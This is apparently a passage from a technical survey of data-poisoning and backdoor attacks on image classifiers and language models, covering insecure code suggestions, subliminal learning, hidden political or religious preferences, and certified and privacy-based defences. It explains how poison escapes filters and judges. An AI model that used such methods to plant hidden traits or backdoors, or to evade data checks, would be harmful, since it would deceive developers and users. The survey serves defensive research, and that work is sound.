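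Yang and colleagues tested their detector with an adaptive attack that used parts of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog", so that the trigger resembled the target's ordinary features. In the strongest version, the triggered images were nearly as similar to clean dogs as clean dogs were to one another, by the detector's measure. The detector still identified the backdoor in 90% of trials. This result is encouraging, but it covers one target class, and the researchers designed both the attack and the defence. They report that the detector also did well against Qi and colleagues' disguised blended image.

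Yang and colleagues also tested other detectors and found lower detection rates than originally reported, which shows why independent tests matter. UNICORN had a reported detection rate of 95% for a patch backdoor at a 5% poison rate. At a 0.1% poison rate, Yang and colleagues measured 54%, and UNICORN also flagged 48% of clean networks. BTI-DBF had a reported detection rate of 100% but detected 72% at the lower poison rate. That was after Yang and colleagues added a threshold, because it had flagged every clean network they tried. The lower poison rate explains part of the difference, so these results do not contradict the original ones. But the attack still worked at 0.1%, and an attacker can choose that rate.

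### A decoy for the backdoor

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, add a small second branch to the network instead of searching for poisoned images. This shortcut runs from the input straight to the final classifier. Early in training, it learns the backdoor more readily than the main branch does, because a trigger is usually simpler than the features of an ordinary class. The defender removes the shortcut after training.

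The difficulty is to keep the backdoor out of the main branch without also losing what the shortcut learned about ordinary images. For each image, the network averages the two branches' predictions, giving the main branch the weight

w = E_main / (E_main + E_shortcut)

where E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. If the shortcut is already confident about an image, with an entropy of 0.1, and the main branch's entropy is 0.9, the main branch gets 90% of the weight. This gives it a chance to learn ordinary images that the shortcut learned first. By itself, it would also expose the main branch to the poison, so the training adds penalties that push the two branches towards different representations and predictions.

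Fixed weights do not solve this problem. Against a patch backdoor, equal weights reduced the attack success rate to zero, but clean accuracy was only 82%. Giving the main branch 90% of the weight throughout raised clean accuracy to 89%, but the attack then succeeded 92% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues tested ten attacks, four of them clean-label, at a default poison rate of 10% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 93% of the time on average without a defence. They report that the decoy reduced the success rate to about 1% or less for every attack, including one designed to be inconspicuous in both pixels and spatial frequencies. SIG's success rate fell from 70.5% to zero. Average clean accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. On data without poison, the defence reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 90.4%.

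The warping attack and another with triggers that vary from image to image were the hardest to trap. Removing any one of the extra penalties let both attacks succeed more than 60% of the time. Zhu and colleagues do not consider attackers who control training, and they expect that poison with more complex content may be harder for the shortcut to capture.

Qi and colleagues' disguised poison is a natural example, because it discourages the network from learning a simple rule about the trigger. It was not among the ten attacks, and it used about 150 mislabelled images, far fewer than the 5,000 that make up 10% of CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues ran their own tests at other poison rates and against attackers who knew about the defence. Their main results also cover only one attack at a time, not the combinations that defeated every defence in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*.

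## Tests on language models

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE normally begin by dividing the training data into classes, but most text for language models has no class labels like "speed limit". Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot (trains an existing model further) on 50,000 questions and answers that include recipes, poems and computer code. The company can rank all 50,000 together, but the ordinary variation between a poem and a recipe may then hide the variation that the poison adds.

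An attack's success is also harder to measure in a language model, because the outputs are open-ended. A traffic-sign network either labels a sign "speed limit" or doesn't, but a chatbot can favour a politician in many ways. Researchers therefore ask it a fixed list of questions and count how often it names him.

An attacker can also poison a language model by spreading a leaning towards one politician over thousands of correct, harmless answers, rather than by mislabelling examples such as stop signs.

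### Insecure code suggestions

Code-completion models suggest the next piece of a program as a programmer types. Their outputs are open-ended, but the attacker usually wants one specific piece of insecure code. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) made such models suggest ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns because it turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext. When the attacker could fine-tune the model directly, the chance that ECB was the top suggestion rose from 0% to 100%. Another attack targeted a single software project, where the chance rose from 0% to 73%. The model almost never put ECB first in other projects.

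Schuster and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker could only add files to public code collections, and found existing defences largely ineffective. The trigger in a targeted attack is text that the victims' files already contain, such as a copyright notice, so a filter has no unusual string to search for and the attacker does not have to change the victim's input. If the trigger were a property of the whole input, such as its length, a word filter would have even less to find.

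In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) tested poison in which the insecure code never appears in full. They scanned the poisoned files with Semgrep, a tool that searches programs for known insecure patterns. When the files contained the insecure code openly, Semgrep flagged 40% of them for one security flaw and more than 80% for each of six others. When the code was disguised, Semgrep flagged no files for five of the seven flaws. It flagged 80 files for each of the other two, because of unrelated code already there.

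Spectral signatures did much better. Rubel and colleagues ranked the whole training set at once, using activations from the trained model's last hidden layer, averaged over the tokens in each piece of code. Poison made up about 2% of the set. Discarding the top-ranked 2% removed more than half of the poison in nine of ten attacks, and roughly three quarters of what was discarded was poisoned. Discarding about 3% removed 80% of the poison. Using more than one direction made no significant difference, unlike in Le and colleagues' tests with rarer poison.

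In the tenth attack, the filter found only 31% of the poison, and it would have had to discard two thirds of the data to find 80%. This poison was the hardest to find, but it also had relatively little effect on the model. At a 2% poison rate, at most 23% of completions did what the attacker wanted.

Rubel and colleagues measured how much poison the filter removed, but they did not measure whether the attack survived retraining. Their tests with smaller amounts of poison give some idea of whether it would. The table shows the share of completions that were insecure when the trigger was present, for two flaws in the smallest model.

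| Poison rate (share of the training set) | Unsafe file access | Weak password hashing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 13% | 32% |
| 1% | 64% | 65% |
| 2% | 66% | 68% |

Removing half of the poison would cut the poison rate from 2% to 1%, where these attacks worked almost as well. Removing 80% would leave 0.4%, which might still be enough for a weaker attack. So although the filter clearly found the poison, a company that discarded only 2% of its data could easily have kept the backdoor.

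The poison in the main tests was also many near-copies of about 40 files. A search for near-duplicates would catch them, and the copies probably made spectral signatures more effective, because very similar examples add variance in a single direction. When Rubel and colleagues avoided near-copies, four of six attacks still produced insecure code in 46% to 64% of completions.

They conclude that only fine-pruning, which removes the neurons least active on clean data and then trains the model further on clean data, offered much protection. It reduced the unsafe-file attack's success rate from 66% to 12%, about the same as without the trigger, and barely affected the model's general performance. However, it requires trusted code. They seem too harsh on spectral signatures, which needed no trusted data and found most of the poison.

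### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A "teacher" model, told to love a particular animal, continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of these lists and ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is. In the main test for wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

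A defender who read the lists would find only numbers. The poisoned data match clean data in topic, format and vocabulary, so a filter that measures any of these can't tell the two apart. But the student learns something from these lists that it would not learn from others, so the difference must be in which numbers the teacher generated.

Researchers have traced part of this trait transfer to a small number of tokens. As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises this work, teachers with different traits would choose the same next token at most positions and different tokens at a few. When researchers exclude the tokens at those few positions, called "divergence tokens", from training, the trait mostly fails to transfer.

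*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that removing divergence tokens was the most effective method for most animals and models. But this requires comparable teachers with other traits, which a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants would struggle to obtain. The study also tested data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. In some cases, removing just 10% of the examples eliminated much of the effect, but the results were inconsistent.

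### Why a shared base model matters

At first, subliminal learning seemed to work only when teacher and student started from the same base model. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls has roughly the same effect on the teacher as adding a fixed list of numbers, v, to its activations:

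h → h + v

Adding v, the model's direction for owls, makes the model talk about owls and slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce. A student trained on those numbers can imitate them by learning something close to v, which makes it favour owls too. In a different model, the direction for owls would affect number choices differently, so a student based on that model would not learn that direction from the same numbers.

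Two of the study's results support this explanation. Traits that the researchers could not produce by adding v directly, including a love of raccoons and frogs, also failed to transfer through data. Across ten traits, v helped a model predict its own teacher's output more reliably than another model's.

A shared base model now looks like a strong advantage for transfer, but not a strict requirement. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) pooled results for six traits and found statistically significant transfer through number lists between models with different starting parameters, training data or architectures. Some of the traits did not transfer significantly on their own.

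Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile for another reason. Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices. Their rank, r, limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets the correction's size. The 50.4% for wolves was at rank 32. The figure was 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512, the latter close to the untrained model's 8.9%. The effect disappeared when all the parameters were trained.

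The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt it had seen in training. A company that changed this prompt after training might therefore remove much of an unwanted trait by accident. But an attacker may be able to guess which prompt the company will use, and with another system prompt, used in both training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's fine-tuning method is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the effect depends on LoRA there.

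### A preference hidden in ordinary answers

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) extended subliminal learning from number lists, which are unlikely training data for a chatbot, to ordinary questions and answers. A teacher model that favours some person, country or religion writes short answers without openly mentioning it, and student models trained on those answers acquire the preference. Unlike earlier subliminal learning, this worked well between unrelated models, for example from Google's Gemma-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

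The tests used four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom) and four student models. To measure success, Draganov and colleagues asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite president" and counted how often it named the target. Over 32 training runs without a defence, students named the target 51% of the time on average. After training on clean answers, the average was 0.25%.

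The attack did not always work. When GPT-4.1 was the teacher in the Stalin tests, no student named him more than 2% of the time, and Draganov and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may have refused to adopt the attitude. In further tests with 30 public figures, many preferences transferred, but with unpredictable strength.

Two kinds of filter examined the text itself. One removed answers containing words that were unusually frequent compared with a reference set. The other asked a language model to judge each answer. Each had a basic and an informed version. The informed word filter compared the poison with clean answers from the same teacher, and the informed judge received a full description of the attack, including its target.

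| Filter | Share of the poison it removed |
|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3–5.4% |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4–5.8% |

On clean answers, the basic word filter had a false positive rate of 3.6% and the basic judge 7.8%, so neither did noticeably better than discarding answers at random. However, both found all the poison in an older attack with a conspicuous trigger word. The informed judge also found all the poison in four other attacks, two of which hid a code in ordinary-looking answers, while removing almost no clean data.

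However, the judge's failure is less surprising given that Draganov and colleagues had already run the poison through a judge based on the same language model and discarded everything it flagged. An attacker could do this too, so the test is realistic for a defender who uses a well-known judge. It is weaker evidence about a judge that the attacker has not been able to try.

Some of the answers that the informed judge removed suggest how innocuous the remaining ones look. One removed answer in the UK data listed "bin liners" among the things that people forget for a party. The expression is British, but few people would call it poison. When Draganov and colleagues had another model reword every answer, "bin liners" became "trash bags".

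Rewording was the most effective of the six defences tested on all four students. After rewording, the attack's average success rate was 36%, compared with 56% after removing a random 10% of the data and 48% after using the informed judge. The paper describes the reductions from rewording and the informed judge as marginal. Rewording's reduction of about a third relative to random removal is more than marginal, although a chatbot that names the attacker's target in 36% of its answers is still badly compromised.

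### Clustering when everything is poisoned

Draganov and colleagues also tested activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE. The table gives the attack success rate for one student, GPT-4.1 Mini, trained on Gemma-3's answers. The trained classifier is a small language model that learned from labelled examples of clean answers and of poison for all four targets.

| Target | No defence | Random removal of 10% | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Rewording | Trained classifier |
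|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 76% | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 65% | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 22% | 0% |
| UK | 46% | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 52% | 36% |

Activation clustering did better than random removal for every target, by an average of ten percentage points. This may be a small real effect, but each figure comes from one training run and only 50 questions. The number of questions alone gives a standard error of about seven points. Random removal also appeared to lower the UK figure by ten points. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE were no better than random removal overall.

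The tests do not show that filters based on representations cannot find this kind of poison. Draganov and colleagues took representations from a separate, general-purpose model that converts text into lists of numbers, rather than using the student's own activations. Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on training to amplify the poison inside the network. A separate model has not been trained on the poison, so there is no particular reason to expect its representations to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Rubel and colleagues used the poisoned model's own last layer and found most of their poison.

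A more basic problem is that every answer in the main datasets was poisoned, while all three methods rely on poison being a minority that differs from a clean majority. A filter that would help on a partly poisoned dataset can therefore look useless in these tests. Suppose a filter removes 60% of poisoned answers and wrongly removes 10% of clean ones. If 4,000 of 10,000 answers were poisoned, it would reduce the poison's share from 40% to about 23%. If all 10,000 were poisoned, it would leave 4,000 answers, all of them still poisoned.

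A training set could realistically be completely poisoned, for example if a company had one outside model write all its training answers and that model were biased. Filtering would be a poor defence in this case, and the company would do better to use another source.

The trained classifier is the most informative of these tests, because it shows that the poison did not match clean data perfectly. Draganov and colleagues give its accuracy as roughly 30% in one place and 40% in another, where guessing between the five kinds of answer would give 20%. It was best at recognising the Stalin data, and the Stalin attack was the only one it stopped completely. The reduction in data can't fully explain this, because 9,346 answers remained in the Stalin set, while the UK attack still worked 36% of the time with only 4,266. The classifier probably removed the answers that carried most of the preference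 for Stalin. But few defenders have access to labelled poison for the exact target of an attack.

Draganov and colleagues also planted a backdoor using a training set that was half clean. Their student models favoured Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, a word many users might type. The clean half makes this a fairer test of filtering, and neither the informed judge nor rewording removed the backdoor. But their main backdoor results do not include activation clustering or spectral signatures, so those methods still lack their most useful test, which would use partly poisoned data and the student's own activations.

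### Share matters more than number

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data. Draganov and colleagues found that the share mattered more. In their tests, a set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which is also 40% poisoned.

The reason may be that a trigger phrase almost never appears in clean text, so clean examples do little to correct what the model learns about it. A general preference affects the tone and content of many answers, so every clean answer weakens it slightly. If so, a company can weaken the attack without identifying any poison. In the example with 4,000 poisoned answers out of 10,000, adding 10,000 clean ones would halve the poison's share to 20%. But the company would need to trust those answers, and Draganov and colleagues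 point out that enough trustworthy data may be hard to find.

The attack also worked better when the poisoned answers were to more open questions. Students trained on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open questions, such as requests for a story, named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for 5,000 answers to less open questions. A defender might therefore check the sources of stories and opinions more carefully than those of arithmetic. However, poisoned answers to narrow questions still strengthened the attack when Draganov and colleagues combined them with answers to open ones.

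Using several sources helps only if some of them are clean. When Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1, both with the same preference, each supplied half of the answers, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target 22% to 44% of the time.

### Signs after training

When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, a judge flagged them as suspicious in 100% of the tests, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well on the models with a backdoor. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over many turns, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

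Low scores on ordinary benchmarks may also be a sign of poisoning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 23% and 36% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, after training on Gemma-3's poisoned answers, and 56% after training on its clean answers. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher the difference was smaller, with scores of 56% to 63% on poisoned answers and 70% on clean ones. A company with only the poisoned data would have no clean version for comparison, and training a model to give short answers might lower its score anyway. Still, a fall this large would be a reason for a developer to look more closely at the data.

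A defender can also inspect what training changed in the model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports identifying a student's traits by comparing its LoRA correction with directions for different words in the base model. This method doesn't require the training data.

### What the students may be learning

The shared-vector explanation doesn't fit *Phantom Transfer* well. Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect by adding a vector to the teacher's activations. Success stayed below 20% in most settings, even though the resulting answers were unfiltered and openly praised the target. They say this result confused them.

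Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations from the same kinds of public text. Many models might associate certain words or ways of framing an answer with Britain, for example, even when no single answer looks British. This would explain why the preference passes between unrelated models, partly survives rewording, and transfers better through open questions. But they have not identified the features responsible, so a defender does not yet know what to measure.

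It is also unclear how much the attack depends on the training method. *Phantom Transfer* trained its open-weight students with rank-8 LoRA, within the range where Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning. If the attack also disappeared when all the parameters were trained, companies that already train that way would be safe from it. All the results on the attack here come from one research group, with a single training run for each main condition, so an independent replication would be valuable.

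### Models that reason without words

Some experimental language models reason without writing text, by repeatedly feeding a hidden layer's activations back in as the next input before they answer. A defender cannot read this reasoning but can still apply activation clustering to it. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, tested this with the model's own activations. The attacker was stronger than in the other tests in this section, because they controlled all of training and published the finished model. The defender had to tell inputs containing the trigger from clean inputs, rather than filter training data.

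In a model with 124 million parameters, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.555, barely better than chance. Four other defences could not reduce the attack success rate below 100% without losing too much clean accuracy.

The results for a model with 3 billion parameters are harder to interpret. When the defender had no examples of triggered inputs, k-means had an AUROC of 0.086, and a score based on distance from the centre of the data had 0.001. Parekh counts both as failures. But chance is 0.5, and at 0.001 the distance score ranked almost every triggered input below almost every clean one. Reversing the ranking would give 0.999, so the two kinds of input were clearly separable. The attack pulled triggered inputs into a very tight group, which may have put them closer to the centre than clean inputs. A defender who expected triggered inputs to be far from the centre would have flagged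 clean ones instead.

Activation clustering and two other methods reached at least 0.97 when given samples of both clean and triggered inputs. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples separated the two kinds of input perfectly. Parekh also proved that a working backdoor must leave some difference in the model's final hidden state, but the proof guarantees only that at least one triggered input is separable from one clean input.

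The choice of what to measure mattered here too. One detector did no better than chance when it examined certain later reasoning steps separately, with AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.46, but the sequence as a whole remained detectable, with an AUROC of 0.99 or more. The most practical check Parekh found is to compare the stored numbers for the words in the model's vocabulary with a trusted copy. The attack changed the numbers for a single word, so a defender could find that word without running the model or examining its reasoning.

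## Defences that do not need poison to stand out

When a filter cannot separate poisoned examples from clean ones, a defender can limit how much a few examples can change the model, as norm clipping and the trimmed mean do for contributors' updates. Even without having to find the poison, the defender must assume something about how much of it there is or where it comes from. These defences usually lower accuracy or multiply the computation needed for training.

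### One vote for each part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. An added example affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote.

This works only if adding an example leaves the rest of the division unchanged. If the defender assigned photographs to the parts in turn, one extra photograph would push all the later ones into different parts. Levine and Feizi therefore use a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each photograph to a part using only the photograph itself. Their function adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k. They also fix the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training, so that the same part always produces the same model.

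Suppose the traffic-sign company divides its 10,000 photographs into 250 parts of about 40 each. When it shows the models a stop sign, 160 vote "stop sign", 59 vote "speed limit" and 31 vote for other signs, so "stop sign" leads by 101 votes. An attacker who adds 50 photographs can at most switch 50 models from "stop sign" to "speed limit", and each switch cuts the lead by two. "Stop sign" still wins by 110 to 109, however ordinary the added photographs look and whether or not their labels are correct. In general, the result survives

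r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

additions or deletions, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the defender first subtracts one from the lead.) Altering a photograph counts as a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may belong in a different part. A lead of 101 therefore covers only 25 altered photographs.

The company sees only the votes of models that may already have learned from poison, but the argument also works backwards, from those votes to the result that clean data would have given. If the winning sign leads by 101 votes and the attacker added at most 50 photographs, the same sign would have won had the models been trained without those photographs. This also holds when the company shows the models a stop sign with a sticker. But the proof guarantees only that the answer is the one clean data would have produced,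 and that answer may be wrong.

### Reusing examples in more models

Levine and Feizi's guarantee assumes the worst case, in which every poisoned example reaches a model that had voted for the winner. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) give a less pessimistic guarantee in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. They divide the data into kd smaller parts, train kd models and give each part to d of them. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data, and each example reaches 1/k of the models.

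The d models that receive the same part rarely all vote the same way, which limits how much an attacker can change the result by poisoning that part. Suppose 32 models share a part, and 20 of them vote "stop sign", 8 "speed limit" and 4 something else. Switching them all to "speed limit" cuts the lead of "stop sign" over "speed limit" by two for each of the 20 and by one for each of the 4, or 44 in total. Assuming a cut of two for every model would give 64. The defender adds up the totals for the most damaging parts, one part for each poisoned example, and checks whether the lead is larger than the sum.

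The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the vote classifies correctly with a lead large enough to survive a given number of additions or deletions.

| Method | Models | No poison | 10 changes | 20 changes | 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition aggregation, k = 50 | 50 | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Finite aggregation, k = 50 | 1,600 | 70.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Partition aggregation, k = 250 | 250 | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
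| Finite aggregation, k = 250 | 4,000 | 55.9% | 46.5% | 37.6% | 15.8% |

Finite aggregation improves the guarantee by at most four percentage points here and does not lower clean accuracy, but it requires 16 or 32 times as many models. The choice of k matters more. A larger k can withstand more poison but leaves each model less data to learn from, so a defender needs some idea of how much poison to expect.

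The loss of clean accuracy is severe on CIFAR-10. The vote among 50 models reached 70%, compared with 92.0% for an ordinary unpoisoned network in Qi and colleagues' tests, although a different network design may explain some of the gap. With 50 parts, the guarantee also covers at most 25 changes, fewer than the 50 images Qi and colleagues used to plant a backdoor that worked 70% of the time. Such an attack might still fail against the vote, because the guarantee assumes that every poisoned image gives the attacker control of a whole model.

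Splitting the data reduces accuracy less on simpler tasks. On the MNIST digits, Levine and Feizi divided the data into 3,000 parts of about 20 images. The individual models were right only half the time, but the vote was 93.4% accurate, and for half the test images it would stay correct despite 509 changes to the training data. Their method also does much better if the defender trusts the images and doubts only the labels, because every model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89.0%, and the vote would stay correct for half the test images despite 392 changed labels. This variant does not protect against an attacker who supplies the images.

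### Why language models are hard to partition

The computation is manageable for small networks because each model trains on a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi trained 50 models on CIFAR-10, each in about a minute and a half on one graphics processor. The worse problem with language models is that each one needs a huge amount of text.

A vote among k models cannot be guaranteed to withstand more than k/2 poisoned examples. To withstand the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a company would need at least 500 models. Their 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Splitting that text among 500 models would leave each with 520 million tokens, enough for only 26 million parameters at the same ratio. The smallest model they trained had 600 million parameters. Keeping all 500 models at full size would take 500 times as much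 text, and the company would have to run all of them to answer each question.

Voting is also awkward when answers are open-ended, since two good answers rarely match word for word. The models could vote on each token instead, but a long answer would involve hundreds of votes, and an attacker might need to change only the closest vote. A company could partition only its fine-tuning data and start every model from the same pretrained model. This is much more practical but offers no protection against poison in the pretraining text.

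### Hiding any one example's influence

Researchers developed differential privacy to hide whether any one person's record is in a dataset. It does this by adding randomness, which also limits what one poisoned example can do. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) gives the standard definition. A training algorithm M is differentially private if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

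P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^b · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here b is the privacy budget (usually written ε, but this report uses ε for the poison rate), and δ is a small allowance for failure. The smaller b is, the less any one example can affect the model. A defender can let S be the set of models that contain the attacker's backdoor, and apply the definition once for each poisoned example.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what this guarantees. With δ = 0, m poisoned examples can raise the probability of the attacker's outcome by a factor of at most e^(mb). Suppose b is 1 and a network trained on clean data misreads a stickered stop sign in 1% of training runs. One poisoned photograph can raise that rate to at most 2.7%, two to 7.4%, three to 20% and four to 55%. With five, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

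The guarantee weakens this quickly because each added example multiplies the limit by the same factor. A smaller budget helps but requires more noise. To rule out a rise from 1% to 90% with 250 poisoned examples, b would have to be below about 0.018. Ma and colleagues' attacks on private learners worked once they could poison enough examples, though the learners resisted better than the theory predicted.

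### Clipping and noise in practice

The usual way to train a neural network privately is called DP-SGD. For a batch of B examples with gradients g_i, it computes

g = (1/B) · (Σ g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + noise)

Norm clipping can also be applied to single examples instead of contributors, with random noise added. If each example's gradient is clipped to length C and the batch has B examples, no example can add more than C/B to the length of the average gradient. The noise, whose size is proportional to C, helps hide contributions that small. Using this procedure only to limit poison, without calculating a privacy budget, is called *gradient shaping*, as in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020).

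Clipping gradients and adding noise may work in practice partly because poison does stand out. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), poisoned examples tend to produce longer gradients than clean ones, in different directions, and clipping shortens long gradients most. *HaS-Nets* (2020) tested poison designed to produce smaller gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, ordinary backdoors succeeded 10% to 20% of the time against clipping and light noise, but the new poison succeeded 63% of the time. Heavier noise lowered accuracy on clean data from 91.1% to 86.1% at one setting and to 81.3% at another.

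Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, had better results against an ordinary patch backdoor. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned its last layers on CIFAR-10. The attacker mislabelled 10% of one class, which is about 500 images or 1% of the training set. With a privacy budget of 2, DP-SGD kept the attack success rate at or below 1% with 88.7% clean accuracy, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training. The theorem cannot explain this success, because at that budget its limit becomes too weak to be useful long before 500 examples. The result is therefore experimental evidence about one kind of backdoor.

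The attack succeeded more often when Razmi and colleagues added more poison. Its success rate also depended on the noise, the clipping limit and the optimisation method, which a defender would have to choose without knowing the attack. Accuracy probably fell only slightly because the pretrained network had little left to learn. In Souri and colleagues' tests, training that limits each example's influence and adds noise lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points.

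Razmi and colleagues' most effective defence was a version of PATE without noise. In PATE, 200 "teacher" models train on separate parts of the data and vote on labels for a set of public images, and a "student" model learns from those labels. In the researchers' preferred settings, the student learned only from images on which about 180 teachers agreed. Against the 500-image attack, the version without noise kept the success rate at or below 1%, with 85.0% accuracy. Without noise, PATE has no privacy guarantee, so the protection must come from the vote, as in partition aggregation. The company also has only one model to run. But PATE needs public images, and Razmi and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training set for this.

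These tests all assume that the attacker chooses the poison before training starts. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* considers a model that keeps learning from its users, so an attacker can watch it change and adjust the poison. The researchers calculate an upper limit on the damage and tune the learning algorithm to reduce it. So far they have illustrated this by estimating the averages of bell-shaped distributions, a much simpler task than training a chatbot.

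### Agreement between teachers

Limiting the influence of single examples helps little when every example from one supplier carries the same hidden preference, as in Draganov and colleagues' poisoned answers. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) limits the influence of each supplier instead. It assumes that a company has bought several datasets for the same task and knows which supplier provided each example. It also assumes that more suppliers teach the wanted skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour.

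The company fine-tunes a separate teacher on each dataset, always starting from the same base model. The teachers then write new answers to all the training questions together, one token at a time, and a fresh copy of the base model learns from those answers. For each possible next token v, the simplest rule takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives it,

s(v) = min_i π_i(v)

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the base model gives the word "panda" a probability of 2%, one teacher has learned to love pandas and gives it 40%, and another still gives it 2%. Averaging the two would give 21%, but the minimum is 2%. A second rule compares the teachers with the base model. If they have all raised or all lowered a token's probability, it keeps the smallest of the changes, and otherwise it returns to the base model's probability.

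Narang and colleagues tested this on subliminal learning by giving two teachers the same wanted habit, ending each answer with a joke, but different unwanted habits. One learned a preference for pandas from lists of numbers, and the other learned a preference for eagles. The student trained with the second rule ended 86% of its answers with a joke. Its combined rate of naming the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points higher than the base model's. Pooling the two datasets or averaging what the teachers had learned preserved more of the animal preferences.

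A harder test used four teachers that all learned to recognise what a user was asking for, and between one and three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The second rule requires unanimity, so one good teacher was enough to keep bad advice rare. With this rule, the students gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of 80 answers, even when three of the four teachers did so. Their accuracy at recognising requests was 86% to 88%, compared with 66% for the base model.

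But requiring unanimity also lets one supplier block a useful skill. In another test, three of four teachers had learned to add a joke, and the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. When Narang and colleagues required only three teachers to agree, jokes appeared in 104 of the 128. The relaxed rule also let through bad medical advice, with the number of bad answers out of 80 rising from 1 with one bad teacher to 13 with two and 36 with three. If all the teachers share a trait, even unanimity cannot separate it from the skill.

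This could easily happen in practice. Draganov and colleagues gave two unrelated models the same preference, so a company that bought answers from both would see them agree. One attacker could also pose as several suppliers. Narang and colleagues acknowledge this danger but have not tested suppliers who know the rule and adapt to it. Their medical teachers were not independent either, since within each group, good or bad, they all trained on the same data with different random seeds. The method requires an extra fine-tuning run for each supplier and another for the student, and every teacher has to help write the new answers. After that, the company runs only one model.

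### Knowing where the data came from

The consensus method needs a record of who supplied each example. Such records, known as provenance, are also a defence on their own, because they don't depend on what the data look like. A supplier can sign a dataset with a secret key, which lets the company check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The company can also restrict who may add training data and keep a log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend access controls, tamper-proof logs and auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from.

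Records like these would make it harder for an employee to slip a poisoned file into a training run. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the company can also use them to find everything that supplier contributed, including examples that no filter would flag, and retrain without it.

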